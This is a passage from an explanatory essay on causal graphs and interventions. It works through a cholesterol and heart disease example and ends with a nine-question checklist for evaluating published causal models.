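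Under the circular rule, a defender can keep the model by saying that the action must also have interfered with heart disease directly, because the relation between heart disease and total cholesterol has changed. Only actions that raise LDL and HDL by half a unit each then count, and these give 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, as predicted.

Reversing the arrow doesn't help. The variance of heart disease is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the reversed model predicts that raising mean heart disease by 1 will raise mean total cholesterol by 1/6. But an action that raises mean LDL by 0.5 raises mean heart disease by 1 and raises mean total cholesterol by 0.5, not 1/6. Under the rule that ignores an action's other effects, neither graph is correct, and the researcher needs different variables.

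The circularity result is compatible with using experiments to test causal models. Jørgensen and colleagues recognise that experimental protocols and background knowledge often settle what counts as an intervention. They worry more about cases with no shared practice to rely on. For example, developers could try to make a language model more honest through several kinds of training, and it isn't clear whether these count as the same intervention.

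When a prediction fails, the model may be wrong, or the action may not have been the intervention it was taken to be. The best protection is to describe the action before seeing the result, without mentioning the result. "Turn this tap and touch nothing else" meets that standard, but "change the sprinkler without changing the season's mechanism" doesn't, because people who disagree about the graph will also disagree about whether the owner has done it.

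### A checklist for a published causal graph

Berzuini and Bernardinelli recommend that researchers write a dated "causal record" before starting a study, setting out the competing explanations, the evidence for them and the findings that would lead to a revision. Readers of a published graph can look for similar information by asking these questions:

1. Which actions should the graph help us predict? "Give this drug at this dose" is clear enough to test, but "lower cholesterol" may not be.
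2. Could two ways of setting a variable to the same value have different effects? If so, the graph may need more detailed variables. Variables that are linked by definition also need separate treatment.
3. Why is each missing arrow missing? A study that found no effect is a good reason only if it would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.
4. What could affect two of the variables at once? The answer should cover omitted causes and the way the researchers selected their cases.
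5. Which mechanisms have to stay the same, and why should they? For instance, evidence from people born with a genetic variant may not carry over to a drug that patients start taking late in life.
6. Which independences does the graph imply, and did the authors test them with enough data? If it implies none, a good fit doesn't support it.
7. Is there another graph that fits equally well but would lead to a different decision? This matters especially if a program found the graph, since it may have had no way to choose between the two.
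8. Has anyone tried the action, and did it change what it was supposed to change? The drug tipifarnib blocked its enzyme, but the protein that researchers hoped to disable, KRAS, could stay active through another chemical modification.
9. Did the authors say in advance which result would count against the graph? If they decided only afterwards that a failed experiment "wasn't really" the intervention, they should have evidence for this other than the failed prediction.
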